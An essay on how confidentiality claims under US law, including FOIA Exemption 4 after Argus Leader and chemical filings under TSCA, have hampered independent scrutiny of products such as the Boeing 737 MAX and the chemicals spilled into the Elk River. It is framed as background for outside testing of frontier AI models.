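# How confidentiality claims have weakened independent inspection of hazardous products, and what follows for testing frontier AI models

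## What a confidentiality claim protects and what an inspector needs

Confidential business information (CBI) is information that a company gives to a regulator or another evaluator and asks the recipient to keep from everyone else, because releasing it would harm the company commercially. Makers of chemicals, pesticides, drugs and aircraft hand over a lot of it because US law requires them to show a regulator what they make and how they tested it. A company makes a confidentiality claim when it marks some of that information as CBI. The mark shows only that the company wants the information kept secret, and often nobody has checked whether it should be.

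Confidentiality claims affect safety because inspectors need the same papers that companies want to protect. In an independent inspection, someone who neither makes the product nor answers to its maker examines the product, its tests or its data. The inspector can be a government agency, a university toxicologist or a passengers' group with an engineer on call. In recent years the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have let some outside organisations test their systems. This has revived old disputes over what an outsider may see and publish, with which chemical, drug and bank regulators have decades of experience.

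### Trade secrets and the wider class around them

Trade secrets are a narrow but central part of CBI. Under U.S. federal criminal law (*Definitions*, 2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Many kinds of information can meet these conditions. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, includes business strategies and the knowledge of what does not work.

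Courts use a narrower definition of a trade secret when deciding whether to release government files. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, defines both trade secrets in this sense and a wider class, confidential commercial information. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making goods. It must result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to production. Confidential commercial information is any valuable data that a business uses and that is of a type its owner customarily holds in strict confidence. It need not involve innovation or relate to production. Government lawyers commonly call the two classes together CBI, according to *Exemption 4 of the FOIA*, a set of Department of Justice training slides.

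The way a manufacturer builds an airbag can be a trade secret, but the finished airbag's features and performance cannot. A federal appeals court refused trade-secret status to that information in 2001, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the subject. The manufacturer may still try to claim that the performance figures belong to the second class, which the guide describes as "much larger". An inspector of hazardous products should care more about this class than about trade secrets, because test results, injury counts and performance records mostly fall into it, if they fall into either.

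### When the government may release a company's papers

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if the requester sues, it must justify what it withheld. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that is "privileged or confidential". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the same exemption to define confidential business information (CBI) under the main US chemical law, according to its *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI*. FOIA does not define "confidential", so what companies can protect depends largely on how that word is interpreted.

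For 45 years most courts took the meaning of "confidential" from *National Parks*, a 1974 ruling of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. An agency could withhold commercial information if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in the future, or would probably cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of the company that supplied it. Most disputes were about competitive harm, which had to be shown with evidence, and companies sometimes lost.

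One such loss led to the end of the test. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper looking into possible fraud in the food-stamp programme, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop had taken in food stamps from 2005 to 2010. The department released the shops' names and addresses but not the sums. After hearing two days of evidence, a district judge accepted that the figures would give rival grocers some help but could not find that the harm would be substantial, and so ordered their release. The department did not appeal, but the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, intervened and appealed.

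In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court majority rejected the competitive-harm requirement as something judges had added to the statute. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, feared that the public would lose information "for reasons no better than convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

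Under the old test, a judge asked what would happen if the information came out, whereas now a judge asks how the company treats the information. A company that keeps everything private has therefore mostly met the new test for all its information. In *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, the law professor Varadarajan (2024) calls the test too deferential to firms' own customs of secrecy, though she also finds two limits that appeals courts have since put on it.

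In 2023 the D.C. Circuit limited what counts as "commercial" information, in a case over a request for records on the suppliers of a drug that the federal government used in executions. The government argued that exposure would bring the suppliers bad publicity and lose them business. The court held that this was not enough, because the information must itself concern trade or profit. If other courts follow, a manufacturer cannot withhold a safety finding merely because it is embarrassing.

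The other limit restores a requirement of harm. A 2016 amendment to FOIA lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Second Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in New York, held that the agency must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. A federal judge in California had ruled differently in 2019, holding that the loss of privacy is itself the harm, which means that any record the exemption covers would meet the requirement. The requirement is also not hard to meet when a company can point to a competitor. In August 2026, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), a district court found foreseeable competitive harm and let the government withhold parts of two documents behind Tyson Foods' climate-friendly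 beef label, including the accounting method.

### Why officials lean towards withholding

Exemption 4 by itself only permits an agency to withhold information, but a much older law, the Trade Secrets Act, prohibits some disclosures. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or confidential statistics without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be dismissed. Prosecutors must prove that the official knew the disclosure was forbidden. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived prosecutors' manual, discourages them from using this statute when the official was trying in good faith to comply with FOIA.

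Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit had held that the criminal statute covers at least as much information as Exemption 4. Under that interpretation, an agency must withhold anything the exemption allows it to withhold, unless another law authorises release. The Supreme Court has since widened the exemption, and the Department of Justice accepts that the statute and the exemption may no longer cover the same information. If the statute still covers everything in the wider exemption, then another law "prohibits" disclosure and the 2016 harm requirement no longer applies.

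Whatever the courts decide, individual officials have a stronger incentive to withhold information than to release it. Releasing too much can bring a criminal charge against the official, while withholding too much usually leads, at worst, to a lawsuit against the agency.

Companies can claim confidentiality with little effort. Under the FDA's rule, a firm may mark its own records as exempt from disclosure when it files them or within a reasonable time afterwards, and the mark lasts ten years. If someone requests the records and the agency thinks it may have to release them, the firm has ten working days to object. If the agency overrules the objection, the firm has five more working days to ask a court to stop the release. These protections are fair for a real secret, but they protect a doubtful one just as well because, as Hattingh points out, trade-secret status is often settled only in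 court, and until then a firm has every reason to act as though its information qualifies.

### The steps of an inspection

Any inspection, whoever does it, has to get through roughly the same steps:

1. Identify the product exactly.
2. See how the maker tested it.
3. See the data that the tests produced.
4. Re-analyse the data, without the maker's staff or money.
5. Report the result.
6. Cause someone to act on it, whether a regulator, a court, a buyer or the maker.

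A confidentiality claim can block an inspection at any stage. If the name of a solvent is secret, the people who handle it cannot know that a study showing liver damage applies to them. If the method is secret, as with Tyson's beef, an outsider can read the conclusion on the label but cannot tell whether the calculation behind it was reasonable. A statistician who gets a summary without the data cannot redo the analysis. An inspector who has seen everything but promised to keep it confidential may reach a sound conclusion that the people affected never hear.

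A claim under Exemption 4 keeps a document from everyone except the regulator, who already has it. A regulator may therefore see the whole file while outside scientists see none of it. The usual defence of this arrangement is that one competent reader is enough.

The Boeing 737 MAX case weakens that defence, because Boeing misled a regulator that had the legal power to see whatever it wanted. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, with 346 people aboard. Most of the causes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later identified involved flight-control software called MCAS. When the FAA was deciding what training pilots needed, Boeing had assured it that MCAS could activate only in one extreme manoeuvre. This was untrue, as Boeing later admitted in an agreement with prosecutors.

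After the crashes, Boeing revised the software, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. A passengers' group, FlyersRights, had requested the documents the agency was relying on. According to *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023), the group wanted details of the fixes and the results of flight tests and safety analyses, because independent experts could not judge the aircraft without them. The FAA found more than 100 documents and withheld or redacted most of them.

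In *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency on every point. The court accepted that Boeing's own methods of showing that the aircraft met the regulations were confidential, and that some of the FAA's comments on Boeing's papers could be withheld because they would have revealed what was in the papers. Boeing objected even to releasing tables of contents, which it said offered competitors a "roadmap" to its techniques. Its chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen", but the judges did not think this committed Boeing to releasing any particular document. FlyersRights also argued that the agency could have released more by redacting the documents more narrowly. The court replied that the group, which had not read the withheld pages, had offered no evidence of this.

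None of this shows that the repaired aircraft is unsafe. The FAA spent twenty months on its review and published a summary. Outsiders could read the agency's conclusion but could not check it without the withheld papers, and the agency had been wrong about the same system before.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Companies and regulators have serious arguments on their side, and they are not all the same argument.

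The most familiar argument for confidentiality is that it protects investment. A firm that has paid for years of testing does not want a rival to use the results for free. In the food-stamp case, government witnesses explained that grocers spend heavily on estimating competitors' sales when choosing sites for new shops, and that the real figures would be a windfall. Pesticide makers pressed hard for test data to be treated as property under the Constitution, and courts have treated some of it that way. FOIA adds to the worry because a record that an agency releases to a toxicologist is also open to a competitor. But the argument applies only to information a competitor could use, and much of what an inspector wants, such as a count of injuries, would be of little use to a competitor.

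A second argument for confidentiality is that companies will tell a regulator more if they trust it to keep quiet. The Department of Justice gives this as a purpose of Exemption 4, which it says encourages firms to supply information that is "accurate and reliable". The argument is strongest when disclosure is voluntary. An institute of nuclear power operators used to give safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voluntarily, and in 1992 the D.C. Circuit protected voluntary submissions of that kind so long as the supplier did not customarily publish them. If publication had led the institute to stop sending reports, the regulator would have known less about reactors and the public would have been no better off. The argument is weaker where the law compels a filing, because the company cannot refuse, even if it discloses grudgingly. The D.C. Circuit kept the stricter harm test for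 compelled filings for this reason among others, until the Supreme Court gave both kinds the same treatment in 2019. A promise of confidentiality also does not guarantee candour, since Boeing misled the FAA about MCAS even though the agency had a standing policy against releasing applicants' proprietary data.

Secrecy can also keep a test valid. A company that knows the exact questions in advance can prepare for them and neglect everything else, and its score is then weak evidence about the product. This is a reason for the inspector to keep the questions from the company, so it does not support a company that wants to keep its own data from the inspector. The case for secrecy also weakens with time, because a test that nobody will use again can safely be made public.

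Finally, some information could do harm even if it had no commercial value, such as instructions for making a toxin or breaking into a control system. That danger is a reason to keep the information from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an inspector who can store it safely. A company that would profit from secrecy is also not obviously the right judge of what is too dangerous to publish.

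These reasons vary in importance across the cases ahead. Disputes over pesticide and drug data are mostly about investment. Bank supervisors have worried about candour and about banks learning to pass the test, and their work offers the best case that secrecy has made inspection stronger. All four reasons arise with frontier AI models, often over the same document, and a developer that redacts a page does not always make clear which reason it is relying on.

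## Claims made without proof and rarely checked: US chemical law from 1976 to 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals made in or imported into the United States, though not pesticides, food, drugs or cosmetics. A company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice gives the chemical's identity, how the company will make and use it, the expected volume and any safety data the company already has. TSCA did not require companies to test a new chemical first. *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2010) cites an estimate by EPA managers that close to 85% of notices contained no toxicity data. EPA therefore relied heavily on computer models that predict a chemical's effects from tests on similar molecules. An outside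 toxicologist could not check such a prediction without knowing the chemical's structure, which companies usually claimed as confidential.

The Toxic Substances Control Act prohibited EPA from disclosing confidential business information but made an exception for health and safety studies. Data from these studies could stay secret only if disclosure would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of chemicals in a mixture. Most safety findings therefore did not legally qualify for confidentiality, but companies claimed it for them anyway, and EPA seldom objected.

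### How a claim took effect

In many cases a company could claim confidentiality just by ticking a box, and EPA then had to protect the information until someone overturned the claim. Denison describes that process in *Worse than we thought*, a 2010 article for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. EPA staff usually began by asking the company for a substantiation, its written reasons for the claim. If the reasons looked weak, staff asked the company to agree to disclosure. If it refused, they had to persuade the agency's Office of General Counsel to issue a denial, which was sent by certified mail. The company then had 30 days to ask a court to stop the release. Staff had to repeat this process for each claim they wanted to contest.

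Companies also often marked entire submissions as confidential, although very few documents consist wholly of secrets, according to EPA's proposed rule *Public Information and Confidentiality Regulations* (1994). Staff then had to work out which passages were actually confidential, or ask the company. Even when a company had made no claim, the rules often required EPA to ask whether it wanted to make one before releasing anything the company might object to.

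EPA officials could be prosecuted for releasing too much information, and a training course reminded employees that they were also personally responsible for following the agency's security procedures (EPA 2015). Companies faced no penalty for making false confidentiality claims.

The secrecy also kept the data from other officials. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act*, a 1994 audit by the investigative arm of Congress, EPA guarded CBI as closely as national-security papers classified "secret". Staff could discuss a chemical only in secure areas, had to log and lock up their own meeting notes, and had to erase a computer's memory after using it for confidential data. Most other EPA offices did not know what the files contained, and those that did know did not try to use them because of the trouble involved.

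State regulators could not see the confidential files. When Illinois gained access for a study, with the cooperation of EPA and the companies, its officials found toxicity data that helped them decide which substances to include in emergency plans. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that they also found apparent violations by companies that had given information to EPA but not to the state, which was also supposed to receive it.

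### What EPA's consultants found in the files

In 1992 EPA hired a consultancy, Hampshire Research Associates, to study how confidentiality claims were affecting the law. The consultants could use the agency's internal databases and its records of filings from 1979 to 1990, which had never been open to outsiders. Denison was campaigning to change TSCA when he summarised their report, but GAO had drawn much the same conclusions from it sixteen years earlier.

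Hampshire estimated that companies had claimed at least half of all the information they submitted under TSCA. The rate varied with the type of filing:

| Type of filing | Share containing a confidentiality claim |
|---|---|
| Premanufacture notices for new chemicals | More than 90% |
| Records of significant adverse reactions, requested by EPA | About half |
| Notices of substantial risk | More than 25% |
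| Health and safety studies | More than 20% |

The lowest figure is in some ways the most troubling, because TSCA gave health and safety studies the least protection.

Claims also became more common. From 1979 to 1982, the first four years of the premanufacture programme, about 70% of notices claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. By 1990 the figure was 92%. For notices of substantial risk, which companies must file when they learn of a serious danger, the share with at least one confidentiality claim rose from 15–18% in the mid-1980s to 48% in 1990. Denison describes this as a learning curve, in which companies claimed more as they discovered that doing so had no consequences for them.

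A change in EPA policy may have contributed to the rise in confidentiality claims. Until 1982, EPA required companies to substantiate these claims when they notified it of a new chemical. Claims rose sharply after it dropped the requirement. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group of scholars who favour stronger regulation, also concluded from the Hampshire report that abuse was worst where EPA asked for no justification (*EPA's Lax Confidential Business Information Policy*).

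The policy change cannot explain everything, though. Seven in ten notices hid the chemical's identity even when companies had to give reasons, and the later rise continued for years. Under its 1983 rule on premanufacture notices, EPA still required companies to justify keeping a chemical's identity secret once manufacture began. About half of all notices were for chemicals that never reached the market, so many claims never had to be justified. For the rest, companies had to give written reasons, but EPA usually did not check them.

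EPA began a programme to review confidentiality claims in August 1990. Between September 1990 and May 1991, its staff examined 351 health and safety studies and challenged the claims on 77 of them, or 22%. The companies withdrew or narrowed their claims in every case. By September 1992, companies had withdrawn or narrowed more than 600 claims after inquiries from EPA.

Some of the abandoned claims are hard to defend on any reading of the law. One company sent EPA a draft study of the effects of long-term work with certain chemicals. It claimed that its own name, the union's name, the plant sites and the chemicals' identities were confidential, although it had already given the study to the workers' union representatives. After talking to EPA, it dropped every claim. Another company justified its claim by saying that the health effect it had found was "highly unusual" and might cause unnecessary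 concern. Other companies claimed confidentiality for facts that had appeared in newspapers or their own annual reports.

A company may withdraw a valid claim because the secret is too minor to justify a lawyer's time. The reviews also concentrated on the filings for which TSCA allowed the least secrecy, so they provide little evidence about claims for production methods, where genuine secrets are more likely. For health and safety studies, however, the result is strong. Denison writes that EPA challenged every claim attached to the submissions it examined. This is consistent with the figures, since EPA challenged 22% of studies, close to the share that Hampshire found to contain claims. If he is right, companies gave up all of those claims, not only the weakest.

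### The same problem in 2005 and 2010

EPA never expanded the reviews. In 2005 its officials told GAO that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained some information claimed as confidential, and that the agency challenged about 14 claims a year. It mostly challenged claims covering health and safety studies of chemicals already on the market, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. EPA had not recently studied whether claims were justified and could not say how many were not.

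These figures suggest that a company's chance of facing a challenge was well below 1%. EPA received about 1,500 premanufacture notices a year in this period. If 95% contained claims, about 1,400 did, and 14 challenges would have covered only 1% of those even if every challenge had concerned a new chemical. Most challenges did not, and companies also made claims in many other filings.

Five years later, EPA's Inspector General reported that the office handling the claims did not systematically verify them and deferred to the companies. EPA's head of TSCA security said that up to 90% of premanufacture notices and up to 50% of notices of substantial risk contained claims. Most claims had no expiry date. Some of the protected information was available in the companies' own advertising or in other EPA databases. EPA also found that it had treated information on 530 chemicals as confidential even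 though the companies that submitted it had not asked it to.

Lack of money was part of the reason EPA rarely checked claims. Congress had capped the fee for a premanufacture notice at $2,500 and never raised it, so fees covered only about 11% of the cost of reviewing new chemicals, and they went to the Treasury rather than EPA. Companies paid nothing extra to claim confidentiality. Hampshire had suggested charging for each claim, which would have discouraged frivolous claims and paid for checking the rest.

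### Why nearly every claim paid

A simple inequality shows why companies had so little reason to hold back. A confidentiality claim pays if

(1 − p·r)·b > c + p·r·F

where b is what secrecy is worth to the company, c is the cost of making the claim, p is the chance that the agency reviews it, r is the chance that a reviewed claim fails, and F is the penalty for a claim that fails. The left side is the benefit the company can expect, since it keeps its secret unless the agency both reviews the claim and rejects it. The right side is the cost of claiming plus the expected penalty.

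Under TSCA, c was almost nothing and F was zero, so the right side was about zero. A company therefore stood to gain from a claim whenever b was above zero and rejection was not certain, even if the information was not a trade secret but merely something the company preferred not to discuss.

The inequality also gives an estimate of what a reform would have achieved. In its 1994 proposal, EPA estimated that substantiating a claim to a secret chemical identity would cost about $212 and a senior manager's signature about $157, or roughly $370 together. The table applies these figures to a baseless claim, which would certainly fail a review (r = 1). The $100,000 penalty and the 50% review rate are invented for illustration.

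| Rules | Chance of review | A baseless claim pays if secrecy is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons, no penalty (roughly TSCA) | 1% | $0 |
| Reasons and signature | 1% | $374 |
| Reasons, signature and a $100,000 penalty | 1% | $1,384 |
| Reasons and signature | 50% | $740 |
| Reasons, signature and a $100,000 penalty | 50% | $100,740 |

Paperwork alone would stop only claims worth very little to the company. There may have been many of these, since companies readily dropped claims when asked, and EPA expected its proposal to reduce routine claims. But a company with a finding it badly wanted to hide would readily have paid $370. Frequent checks and a large penalty would deter such a company far better together than separately, because a large penalty adds little when the agency checks one claim in a hundred, and frequent checks add little when failing them brings no penalty.

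They also put little burden on a claimant whose secret is genuine. In that case r is close to zero, so the terms for review and penalty almost disappear, and the claim is worth making whenever secrecy is worth more than the cost of the paperwork. EPA similarly said that if information is worth protecting, it is worth the effort of substantiating the claim.

The formula probably understates how attractive a bad claim was. It treats a rejected claim as worthless, but the company kept its secret until the rejection took effect, and a few years' delay might have been all it wanted. The formula also assumes that someone at the company weighed the consequences. An employee who ticked every box out of habit would have produced the same filings, and under TSCA nothing would have made them stop.

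### The Toxics Release Inventory as a comparison

By contrast, companies rarely made trade-secret claims under a related law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The act created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that industrial plants release or send away as waste. Denison, citing the Hampshire study, reports that companies submitted more than 70,000 forms for 1988 and made 23 trade-secret claims, or about 0.03%.

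The rules for the Inventory were much stricter. A company could claim confidentiality only for a chemical's identity. It had to send its reasons with the form, a senior official had to sign, and a false claim could bring civil or criminal penalties. EPA also had to publish each form with the withheld item marked, so readers could see that something was missing. Under TSCA, by contrast, the agency did not reveal which companies made claims or how often, and an outsider could not tell whether EPA held any relevant data.

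But the two laws also dealt with different chemicals. The Inventory covered about 300 substances that the government had already listed as toxic. Naming one on a form might tell a competitor something about a plant's operations, but it could not reveal a new molecule. A premanufacture notice might reveal one that had taken years of research to develop. Companies would have made fewer claims under the Inventory even with TSCA's lax rules, so the gap between 0.03% and 92% exaggerates the effect of the rules. Hampshire may also have been inclined to favour the Inventory, because the firm's founder was one of the two people who first proposed it, according to a reader's comment under Denison's article.

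Another of Hampshire's findings avoids most of this difficulty. The consultants compared similar data that companies had reported under both laws and found that companies were far more likely to claim confidentiality under TSCA. GAO noted that some even claimed confidentiality under TSCA for information that EPA had already published in the Inventory. Since the information reported under the two laws was nearly the same, its sensitivity cannot explain the difference, and the rules probably do.

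The evidence cannot show which of the rules mattered most, because they all came into force together. The signature may have contributed little, since a senior manager had already signed most of the filings with claims in a small sample of TSCA filings that EPA examined. TSCA's own requirement for written reasons, which applied to chemicals entering production, suggests that such reasons help less than one would hope if no one reads them. The more likely causes are therefore the penalties, the narrow list of what a company could claim, and the public marking of each gap.

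Other countries had stricter rules on confidentiality claims for the same kinds of industrial chemical. When GAO visited in the early 1990s, Sweden generally limited claims to chemical identity and some business facts, such as production volume, and required companies to submit evidence that disclosure would hurt them. Germany generally did not allow claims for evaluations of toxicity tests, and Canada generally did not allow them for a chemical's uses or for instructions on handling it safely. GAO gave no figures for how often companies made claims in these countries, so the comparison shows only that stricter rules were workable.

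### What the industry said

All twelve chemical industry representatives who commented on the Hampshire study were sceptical of its conclusions. They argued that TSCA existed to give EPA the facts it needed to regulate chemicals, not to supply other organisations with data. They were most concerned about new chemicals, because a competitor who learned a substance's identity before it reached the market could infer the direction of a company's research and how close the company was to a product. According to GAO, EPA replied that it was concentrating on chemicals that had already passed review and that companies could legally sell.

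In the debate before the 1983 rule, companies told EPA that disclosing a chemical's identity whenever someone had submitted a health study would penalise the firms that carried out studies. TSCA did not require testing, so a firm that tested its chemical might lose a secret that a less careful competitor could keep. EPA compromised by disclosing the identity only where a reader needed it to interpret the study, and only if this would not reveal a confidential process or mixture. A requirement to test every new chemical would have answered the companies' objection better, because no firm could then have protected its secret by avoiding tests.

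Most of the industry's commentators, though critical, accepted Hampshire's basic finding that companies made improper claims. They thought EPA could deal with the problem through workshops, newsletters and question-and-answer bulletins. That would be a reasonable remedy for mistakes, which some companies surely made, but it would not stop a company that understood the rules and saw that there was no penalty for breaking them.

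In November 1994, EPA proposed tougher measures, including written reasons for some claims at the time of filing, a senior manager's signature and a framework for letting claims expire. Based on EPA's own estimates, the new paperwork would have cost the affected companies about $1 million a year in total. GAO found that by 2005 EPA had put few of its planned reforms into effect, though it had begun requiring companies that wanted to hide a plant site's identity to give reasons when they made the claim. EPA officials said companies had worried about the cost of new procedures and about leaks to competitors if states could see the files.

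Yet industry representatives told GAO in the same year that they did not object in principle to renewing their claims after five years or more, or to letting states see the data under proper safeguards. Congress did not make either change until 2016.

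## Withheld names: safety findings that cannot be tied to a product

When a company warns EPA of a serious danger in a notice of substantial risk, it can keep part of the notice confidential. Under the procedure in EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information*, the company sends a complete copy and a copy for the public file that omits whatever it claims as confidential. In the public copy, it often replaces the chemical's identity with a vague generic name.

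Suppose a notice reports that a substance damaged the nerves of rats, and the public copy calls the substance a "modified amine". Hardly anyone can use that finding. A worker cannot tell whether the drum beside him contains the substance, and a doctor cannot connect it with a patient's numb hands. A state agency does not know what to look for in a river. A scientist who doubts the result cannot buy the substance and repeat the test. EPA wrote in *Claims of Confidentiality of Certain Chemical Identities* (2010) that the public sees only that "some unidentified chemical substance" might present a substantial risk.

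The Hampshire consultants found that companies had claimed confidentiality in more than 25% of these notices, and Denison reports that 80% of those claims covered the chemical's identity. In at least one notice in five, companies therefore warned of a danger without naming the chemical.

The company that called its finding "highly unusual" had filed one of these notices. It hid its own name and the chemical's, and told EPA that it wanted to do more research before the public heard of the effect. That reason had nothing to do with competitors, and Congress wanted these warnings early, even though a scientist might reasonably want to confirm a surprising result first.

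### Whether the name is part of the study

TSCA protected little in a health and safety study beyond manufacturing processes and the proportions of mixtures, so a chemical's name was harder to keep confidential if it counted as part of the study. The law's definition of a study covered any research into how a chemical affects human health or the environment, along with the underlying data. It does not mention the chemical's name, but EPA's regulations treated the name as part of the study.

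Companies argued that, regardless of the definition, disclosing a substance's name amounts to disclosing the process for making it, because a skilled competitor who learns what the substance is can often work out how to make it.

EPA took no public position on withheld chemical names until 2010. In January it announced that it would reject claims that a name was confidential in notices of substantial risk if the chemical was already on the public part of the TSCA Inventory, the list of chemicals in US commerce. Competitors could already read those names, so the claims concealed only which of the listed chemicals had produced the worrying result. In May EPA extended the policy to other chemicals and to health and safety studies generally, with reviews to begin in August.

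EPA answered the companies' argument with the example of formaldehyde. Any chemist can work out that formaldehyde can be made by oxidising methanol, but this knowledge comes from training, not from the name. EPA argued that if it had to protect every name from which a competitor could infer a process, it could hardly ever disclose one, and the rule on safety studies would have little effect. EPA did accept that some names contain process information. One polymer's official name lists safflower oil, adipic acid, glycerol and phthalic anhydride, the materials it is made from. EPA expected to protect such names or publish them without the revealing part.

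EPA's interpretation fits the statute better than the companies', since Congress protected processes and did not exempt names from disclosure. But it does not resolve their commercial complaint, because a firm that loses a market to an imitator is harmed just as much if the imitator worked out the last step alone. In the Chemical Regulation Reporter (2012), industry lawyers urged EPA to reconsider.

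EPA also went back through old files. EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA* describes a plan to review, between 2011 and 2015, more than 22,000 cases in which companies had claimed a chemical's identity as confidential and which might contain safety studies. PCI Magazine's *EPA Releases Formerly Confidential Chemical Information* reported that 577 identities had lost their confidential status since 2009 and that the public could by then read more than 1,000 studies that had been unavailable or hard to obtain.

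When Congress amended TSCA in 2016, it kept the rule on safety studies but added wording that both sides can cite. The statute, as published on govinfo, does not authorise disclosure of information, "including formulas (including molecular structures)", that discloses a manufacturing process. Companies can point out that Congress now mentions structures. But a structure is still protected only if it discloses a process, and the amendment does not define "discloses", the term in dispute.

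The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) complained that EPA was still letting companies hide chemical identities in notices of substantial risk for chemicals on the market, although EDF believed that none of the law's exceptions applied. EDF also challenged a later EPA rule in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that it defined a health and safety study too narrowly and that the term should cover the entire document. It also objected that the rule limits public access to a new chemical's identity whenever the company claims that identity as confidential in the safety documents it files with its application. The court denied EDF's petition (Justia, *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, 2024).

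### The Elk River spill

On the morning of 9 January 2014, people in Charleston, West Virginia, complained of a strong smell of liquorice. State inspectors traced it to Freedom Industries, where a tank was leaking into the Elk River about a mile and a half upstream of the city's water intake. An employee first told the inspectors that nothing was wrong, but shortly before noon he reported a leak of crude MCHM, a mixture used to separate coal from rock and clay. At 5.50 p.m. the water company told its customers, about 300,000 people, not to use their tap water. (Manuel 2014, *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*)

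The state asked the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) how much MCHM people could safely drink. The mixture's name was widely known by then, but almost no toxicity data were available. The National Library of Medicine had only the safety data sheet from the manufacturer, Eastman Chemical Company. The sheet's one figure for swallowing was the dose that kills half the rats that receive it, 825 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is a poor guide to the amount that causes no harm.

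Eastman had better data from a 1990 rat study of MCHM, which reported no effect at a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram. It had never published the study or mentioned it in the 2005 or 2011 version of its safety sheet.

Accounts differ on when CDC received this study. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports that Eastman released seven proprietary studies on the evening of 10 January, and that CDC used them with the safety sheet to set a limit of 1 part per million (ppm). Denison (2014), in *"Epic fail" in West Virginia chemical spill*, writes that CDC first derived the limit from the lethal dose alone and later said it was based on the 1990 study. Manuel also writes that CDC started from the lethal dose. CDC may have done the calculation twice within a few days. The public saw only summaries of the studies, and not until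 16 January, three days after the water company began telling some districts that their water was safe.

The calculation from the 1990 study was simple. CDC took the no-effect dose, assumed a small child drinking a litre of water a day, and divided by a safety margin to allow for differences between rats and people, for unusually sensitive people and for weak evidence. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Program on Chemicals Spilled into the Elk River* (2016) equates 1 ppm with a daily dose of about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, which implies a child of 10 kilograms and a margin of 1,000:

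(100 mg/kg × 10 kg) ÷ (1,000 × 1 litre) = 1 mg per litre, or 1 ppm

The result depends heavily on the first number, which outsiders could not check. Jennifer Sass, a toxicologist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, noted that Eastman had given each dose to only two male and two female rats. The summary also recorded changes in body and organ weight at the lowest dose, which Eastman had dismissed as statistically insignificant or inconsistent. Sass calculated that CDC's limit would have been 40 times lower, or 0.025 ppm, if it had counted those changes as effects. The water company lifted its order for the last districts on 18 January, when samples were consistently below 0.05 ppm, so some of that water might have exceeded her limit.

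A re-analysis would have helped settle the matter, but Eastman's summary did not contain the measurements. It used arrows and a scale from one to three for "slight", "moderate" and "great" changes, without defining the terms. The study had also used nearly pure MCHM, not the crude mixture in the river.

On 21 January, twelve days after the leak, Freedom disclosed that the tank had also contained a second chemical, PPH. Denison writes in *Yet another chemical identified as present in West Virginia chemical spill* that Freedom's safety sheet described PPH as "polyglycol ethers" and withheld the specific identity as "proprietary". He searched a large government database for "PPH" that night and learned nothing more. In a statement printed in WV MetroNews' *Freedom says second chemical in tank that leaked* (2014), CDC could only call it a "proprietary mixture". The next day Freedom revealed that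 PPH was a blend of two Dow Chemical products. With those products' names, people could find Dow's own safety sheets, which contained considerable toxicity data. Freedom had copied almost none of it into its sheet.

Secrecy was only one reason why information was missing:

| What people lacked | Why | When they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Eastman's rat studies | Eastman had not published them | Officials: 10 January, according to CSB; public: 16 January, in summary |
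| The fact that PPH was in the tank | Freedom did not report it | 21 January |
| The identity of PPH | Freedom's safety sheet withheld it as proprietary | 22 January |
| Studies of MCHM's effects on unborn animals | Nobody had done any | After the spill, from the National Toxicology Program |

Freedom failed to report PPH for twelve days, and the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Freedom verifies two chemicals (Crude MCHM, PPH) in tank* says such a failure violates state code. No reform of confidentiality claims would have prevented it. Publishing every secret file also would not have shown whether the water was safe for pregnant women, whom the state advised on 15 January to drink bottled water until tests could no longer detect MCHM.

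The federal National Toxicology Program then did many of the missing studies. Rat fetuses weighed less than expected when their mothers received 200 or 400 milligrams per kilogram a day, and some were malformed at the higher dose. These doses were thousands of times what a pregnant woman would have received from water at CDC's limit of 1 ppm. The smallest dose of crude MCHM that changed gene activity in rats' livers was about 5 milligrams per kilogram, some 50 times the dose from water at that limit. The programme concluded that the limit had been adequate. An analysis of birth certificates found no meaningful difference in birth weight linked to the timing of the spill, according to the programme's page *West Virginia Chemical Spill*.

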